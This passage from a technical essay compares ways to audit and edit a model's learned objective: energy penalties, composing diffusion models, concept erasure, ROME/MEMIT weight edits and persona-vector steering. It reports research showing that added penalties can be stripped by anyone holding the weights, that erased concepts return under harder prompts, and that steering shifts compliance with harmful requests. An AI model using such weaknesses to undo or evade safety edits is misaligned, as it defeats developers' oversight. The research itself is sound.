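All these methods assume that a model's preferences have a shorter description than the model itself. The fitted utilities are some evidence that they do, especially in larger models. But the dependence on question format and Anthropic's concern about context-dependent misalignment suggest that a model might instead have many tendencies, each tied to particular circumstances. The evidence doesn't settle which view is more accurate, and a model could have a few general preferences along with many local ones.

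For the delivery robot, a compact objective might be a lawn penalty of 1 on every trip. But suppose the penalty depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about the trip, such as whether it is raining or whether the customer is in a hurry. If each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, 21 numbers describe the penalty completely. If the facts interact in arbitrary ways, an accurate description has to list about a million penalties, one for each combination of facts.

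An energy-based model with those preferences would have the same million penalties. Like an autoregressive model, it would give an auditor a number for any particular trip, but it would have no general aversion to lawns for that number to reveal. The auditor would have to choose which trips to check, and the model's design would matter mainly because it affects how much work each check takes.

Comparing two final answers could take less computation with an energy-based model than with the language models that companies now deploy, because many of these write long hidden reasoning before they answer. With an energy defined directly on answers, an auditor could compare more pairs for the same computation, provided that the system's search reliably finds the answers to which it gives low energy.

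## Editing an objective and checking that the edit holds

When an audit finds an unwanted preference, developers will want to change it without disturbing the rest of the model. If the model has an explicit energy, the simplest edit is to add a number to it. Suppose plan A, the delivery robot's usual route, now passes a building site, and the engineers add a penalty of 5 to the plan's energy. The energies of the three plans change from 0, 1 and 2 to 5, 1 and 2, and their probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.01, 0.72 and 0.27. Plan B is still 2.7 times as likely as plan C, because neither of their energies changed.

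### Arithmetic on energies

Engineers can combine whole requirements in the same way. Let each requirement have an energy of 0 where a plan meets it and 10 where a plan breaks it. Dai and Du give three operations:

- "and" is the sum, E₁ + E₂
- "or" is the soft minimum, −log(exp(−E₁) + exp(−E₂)), which stays close to the smaller of the two energies
- "but not" is the difference, E₁ − E₂ + 10, where the 10 brings the lowest energy back to zero

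The table applies them to "keeps to the path" and "travels by day".

| Plan | Path | Day | Path and day | Path or day | Path but not day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, day | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 10 |
| Lawn, day | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Path, night | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawn, night | 10 | 10 | 20 | 9.3 | 10 |

Image generators use similar arithmetic when they follow a prompt. Under classifier-free guidance, a diffusion model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler follows the energy

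(1 + w) · E(image | prompt) − w · E(image),

where w is the strength of the guidance. Subtracting the energy of images in general exaggerates whatever distinguishes images that fit the prompt. Guidance therefore edits what the system produces while leaving the network alone, as does steering with a reward extracted from two diffusion models.

### The same penalty in a language model

An autoregressive model writes the route before the time, so it must account for the penalty on plan A before plan A is complete. The obvious edit, subtracting 5 from the logit of "day" after "path", gives the wrong result.

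| Plan | Before the edit | Penalty on the whole plan | Penalty on the last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: path, day | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B: lawn, day | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| C: path, night | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

The model still chooses "path" three times out of four, and then it has little option but to travel at night. To get the right answer, the edit must also make "path" less likely, by an amount that depends on what would have followed it. In general, the new probability of a token is proportional to its old probability multiplied by

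average of exp(−penalty) over the continuations that the old model would write.

For "lawn" this average is 1. For "path" it is 0.88 × exp(−5) + 0.12 × 1, or about 0.125, which lowers the probability of "path" from 0.76 to 0.28. Real text has a huge number of possible continuations after every prefix, so developers can only estimate the average. Diffusion models have the same difficulty when engineers steer them towards a reward that depends on the finished output. Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, note that the required look-ahead function is generally intractable, and that engineers usually replace it with the reward for a guess at the finished output.

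Developers can avoid the estimate by letting the language model write complete plans and keeping each one with probability exp(−penalty). In the example, this keeps about a third of the plans, with exactly the right probabilities. It takes much more computation if the penalty applies to nearly everything the model writes. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the penalty, which, as Dai and Du point out, means doing the computation for the search once, during training. An energy-based model also requires a search, since adding 5 to an energy does not produce a plan. Its advantage is that developers can easily write down the exact edit, though carrying it out may still be hard.

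### Where the arithmetic fails

Separately trained energies have no common scale, so the right size for a penalty is hard to choose. An "or" also depends on where each energy has its zero. Adding 5 to every energy in one model has no effect on an "and", but in an "or" it makes that model's outputs about 148 times rarer relative to the other's. To mix two models in known proportions, engineers need the ratio of their partition functions.

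Adding energies can also count a preference twice. Suppose engineers have one model of deliveries in rain and another of deliveries of fragile parcels, and both learned a lawn penalty of 1 from the same drivers' general habits. Adding the two energies gives a lawn penalty of 2. Dai and Du use Bayes' rule to derive a correction. Subtracting the energy of a model of all deliveries brings the penalty back to 1. This is valid if rain and fragility are independent once the plan is known.

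Subtracting one energy function from another may leave no valid distribution. If engineers subtract the energy of a narrow bell curve from that of a broad one, the result keeps falling with distance from the centre, so a search for low energy never settles and produces ever stranger outputs.

Even a correct sum can be hard to sample from, because its energy is low only where every part assigns low energy. That region may be small and far from the usual outputs of any part.

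### Adding two diffusion models

*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) describes a further problem with diffusion models. The product of two distributions favours outputs that are likely under both, and for clean outputs its score is the sum of their scores. But to generate from the product, a sampler needs the score of the product after noise has been added to it. Summing the two models' scores at each noise level instead gives the score of the product of two distributions that were noised separately.

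*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Averaging the energies of two bell curves centred on zero, with variances of 0.1 and 10, should give a bell curve with a variance of about 0.2. A deterministic sampler that follows the average of the two scores at each noise level produces a variance of 1, about five times too large.

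Du and colleagues concluded that the problem came from the sampler rather than the models. They fix this by taking several extra random steps at each noise level, so that the samples settle into the intended distribution before moving to the next level. With an explicit energy, the sampler can also accept or reject each step based on the change in energy, which removes the error caused by step size. They also pointed out that scores alone can't define an "or", because the right direction at any point depends on which model gives that point more probability.

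*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) corrects the error with sequential Monte Carlo instead. The sampler runs many candidates side by side and gives each a weight. In a plain product of two models, a candidate gains weight relative to the others while the models' arrows point in similar directions. The sampler periodically copies candidates with high weights and drops those with low ones. Computing the weights takes no extra runs of the networks, and the models don't need an explicit energy.

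They tested this on Stable Diffusion XL with eight prompts, each asking for two objects in two colours. On an automatic check of whether the images matched the prompts, ordinary guidance scored 0.16 and the corrected version scored 0.28. But the corrected version generated 64 candidates for every image it kept and used a different guidance strength, so the gain is not all due to the correction itself. The researchers also combined models of molecules that bind to two different proteins. With their strongest setting, a combined measure of predicted binding to both proteins rose from 68.1 to 75.5, while the diversity of the molecules fell from 0.88 to 0.81. Thornton and colleagues also lost variety when they used their distilled energies to combine a model of men's faces with a model of faces with glasses. This produced men with glasses, but some faces appeared repeatedly.

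Mattar and Freedman extended the method to arbitrary combinations, including "or", by tracking each model's probability along the path. They tested it on bell curves and handwritten digits.

Correcting the sampler is not enough if the models are wrong about the outputs the edit favours. Soiffer and colleagues found that this error often outweighs sampling error when the combined model favours outputs on which the original models had little data, and that sequential Monte Carlo then makes the results worse. They conjecture that no method applied only at generation time can solve the problem efficiently in such cases. The robot could have the same problem. After the penalty on plan A, nearly all its trips follow plans B and C, which together made up only a third of trips before. Any errors in the energies of B and C therefore affect much more of what the robot does than they did before the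 edit.

### An added term leaves the old preference in place

These edits don't change what the networks learned. Plan A still scores 0 in the robot's learned energy, so the robot will choose it again if someone runs the network without the penalty. Engineers may welcome this, since they can read the added term and remove it if it causes trouble. It is a risk if other people can get the weights, because they can remove the penalty too.

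Cancelling a learned preference with an added term is harder than adding a new preference, because the engineers have to know how strong the learned one is in every situation. If the network learned a lawn penalty of 1 in dry weather and 3 in rain, subtracting 1 leaves a penalty of 2 in rain.

In the small Boltzmann machine with one unit for the lawn and one for night, engineers can change the learned parameters directly. Setting the lawn bias from −1 to 0 lowers the energy of plan B from 1 to 0 and that of crossing the lawn at night from 13 to 12, and changes no other energies. Hidden units make the effects of such edits less isolated, because a single weight then affects many visible states. The protein designers who controlled a machine through its hidden units fixed those units during sampling and did not change the weights.

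### Erasing concepts from image models

Concept erasure changes an image generator's weights so that it no longer draws a particular person, object or artistic style, even when a user asks for it. Recent methods are fast. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor, with little damage to the model's pictures of other celebrities.

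Erasing concepts one after another does more damage because each edit can interfere with the one before it. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) measured a model after 100 successive erasures, with and without two safeguards.

| After 100 erasures | Without safeguards | With both safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on erased celebrities (lower is better) | 0.3% | 3.5% |
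| Accuracy on retained celebrities (higher is better) | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| FID on ordinary prompts (lower is better) | 107.2 | 46.2 |

The safeguards made the erasure slightly less complete and spared much of the rest of the model.

Tests with ordinary prompts can make an erasure look more durable than it is. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion reproduced the target concepts 96 per cent of the time before erasure, and that three erasure methods reduced this to between 15 and 27 per cent. On a harder set of prompts, the concepts reappeared much more often with two of the methods. The rate stayed about the same with the third, whose developers had trained it against such prompts. A model with a low reproduction rate may therefore still be able to draw the concept when prompted in other ways.

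Tests of an erasure should also cover related concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that a model with "vehicle" erased should also be unable to draw a car or a red car, which most earlier tests did not check. Its benchmark tests for this, for damage to neighbouring concepts and for attributes that end up on the wrong object, and it finds failures that earlier benchmarks missed.

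Erasing a concept is an imprecise way to edit an objective because it removes a model's ability to depict the concept along with any unwanted tendency to do so. If an image model tends to add blood to pictures unprompted, a precise edit would remove only that tendency, whereas erasing blood would also leave the model unable to illustrate a surgery textbook.

### Rewriting weights in transformers

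Weight editing in language models began with facts. ROME, a method from 2022, treats a weight matrix W in one layer as a memory. The name of a subject, such as "Paris", produces a vector k inside the network, and the matrix turns k into the vector Wk, which later layers use to complete the sentence. ROME finds a vector m that would lead to the desired new answer, then changes the matrix so that k produces m. The simplest change that does this is

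W_new = W + (m − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Any input at right angles to k gives the same output as before, while inputs similar to k give partly changed outputs. To limit the damage to other subjects, ROME also uses statistics about how the model represents them. A later method, MEMIT, spreads many such changes over several layers.

The layer that ROME edits was chosen by causal tracing, a method since applied to diffusion language models too. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this choice by checking whether edits work best where tracing locates a fact, and found no such relation across 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the success of edits, and adding the tracing results raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. Edits to early and middle layers worked well whether or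 not tracing located the fact there, so in this case inspecting the model more closely did not help with editing it.

A successful edit does not confirm a read-out either. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated an experiment that had made a model more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. With the original kind of adjustment, these heads worked much better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible adjustment at each location. With those adjustments, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Five of 24 randomly selected single heads did too. Editing what an auditor has read is a necessary test of a causal read-out, but a successful edit is weak evidence unless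 the same effort fails elsewhere.

Researchers usually judge an edited fact by three criteria, which *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* lists: the new answer appears on the original prompt, it appears on paraphrases, and unrelated answers stay the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, show that an edit can do well on the usual tests without the model learning the fact. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods. In one example, they changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Edited models also tended to answer "English" when the sentence began "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

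After MEMIT edited one standard set of facts in a Llama model, the model gave the new answer 98 per cent of the time in the ordinary sentence and 69 per cent of the time in the negated one. On another set of facts, the figure for negated sentences was only 6 per cent. The negation test is imperfect because "is not" has no single correct ending. Asking the model whether the new statement is true is a clearer test. By that test, MEMIT changed how a Qwen model finishes a sentence more than what it treats as true. The model produced the new answer 93 per cent of the time but judged the corresponding statement true only 37 per cent of the time.

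Long series of edits cause further damage. *ALOE* (2026) tested series of up to 1,301 edits. On two Llama models, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their effect on one standard benchmark. On a Qwen model, ROME kept its edits but did not preserve most unrelated answers. Liu and colleagues' versions of these methods lasted longer, probably because those versions edited in batches of 100 and protected earlier edits. The method *ALOE* introduces kept at least 95 per cent of edits and 98 per cent of unrelated answers in every test, though these tests did not include negation.

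Preferences are harder to edit than facts because there is no single vector k to change. A fact's k comes from the name of its subject, but a dislike of lawns, for example, may affect any sentence about routes, gardens or shortcuts.

### Steering and persona vectors

Steering acts on broad tendencies instead. Researchers collect a model's activations on texts that show some trait and on texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction v. During generation, they change the activations h in one layer to

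h + c · v,

where c sets the strength and a negative c suppresses the trait. When the trait is one of character, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up, researchers call v a persona vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a typical recipe: 20 prompts, each combined with five phrasings of an instruction to show the trait, and a second language model that scores the answers for the trait and for coherence.

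Steering at modest strengths reduces general ability only slightly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell by only a couple of percentage points. The same review describes large differences between prompts. Some answers change strongly, while others hardly change or change in the wrong direction, and rephrasing the prompt often weakens the effect.

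Developers can also use a persona vector to influence what a model learns. In preventative steering, they add the vector during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait, then remove it afterwards. Because the vector already produces the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models, using data that taught either flattery or making things up. Without steering, the models showed the trait in 89 to 100 per cent of cases after fine-tuning. The table gives the results at the highest steering strength, along with the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the models obeyed.

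| Model and trait | Trait remaining | Harmful requests obeyed, no steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, flattery | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, flattery | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, flattery | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, making things up | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, making things up | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, making things up | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

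The vector for making things up affected the models' refusals much more than their tendency to make things up. This side effect was welcome, because fine-tuning on the false answers had made the models more willing to obey harmful requests. But general measures did not reveal it. Coherence held steady, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of tests.

A single safety test could also have missed a decline in safety. In the flattery setting with the larger Qwen model, HarmBench showed no difference, but compliance with unsafe prompts on another benchmark rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences may be noise.

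Suppressing the traits during generation in the original models, without fine-tuning, brought both below 6 per cent. These models had shown the traits only 4 to 34 per cent of the time before suppression, so the figures don't show which method is stronger. In one of the six cases, coherence fell to 40 per cent.

### How the edits compare

| Edit | Precision | Side effects | Durability | How to check it |
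|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty added to an energy | Exact where its rule applies | None on the ranking of other outputs | Lasts while the term is in use | Read the rule, then test the search |
| Bias in a Boltzmann machine without hidden units | Exact | None on states where that unit is off | Lasts until retraining | Calculate from the formula |
| Two diffusion models combined | Approximate, even with corrected sampling | Less variety | Lasts while both models run | Examine samples |
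| Concept erasure | Good for the named concept | Neighbouring concepts, image quality | Often weaker on harder prompts | Test many kinds of prompt |
| Weight editing | Good for the edited sentence | Other facts, after many edits | Older methods fail in long series | Paraphrase, negate, ask true or false |
| Persona vectors | Varies between prompts | Refusals, sometimes coherence | Lasts while applied, or in the weights if used in training | Several safety benchmarks |

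The entries for diffusion models and transformers come mostly from edits to concepts, facts and traits that researchers chose in advance, so they are indirect evidence about editing an objective that an audit has discovered. Feature steering in a reward model is closer evidence because it changes a learned score directly, but researchers picked the feature there too.

Developers who edit a language model have both versions, so they can check the edit with the log-ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old model's. After a correct penalty on plan A, the log-ratios for plans A, B and C are −3.92, 1.08 and 1.08. Plan A has lost 5 relative to the others, and the gap between B and C is unchanged. After the faulty edit to the last token, the log-ratios are −2.92, 0 and 2.08, which shows the unintended bonus for night travel. The check works for any number of token-level changes, and developers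 don't need to know where in the network the edit was made.

As in an audit, developers can check an edit only on the outputs they think to compare. The same is true after they retrain a deep energy network. A written penalty avoids this problem because developers can tell in advance from its rule which plans it affects.
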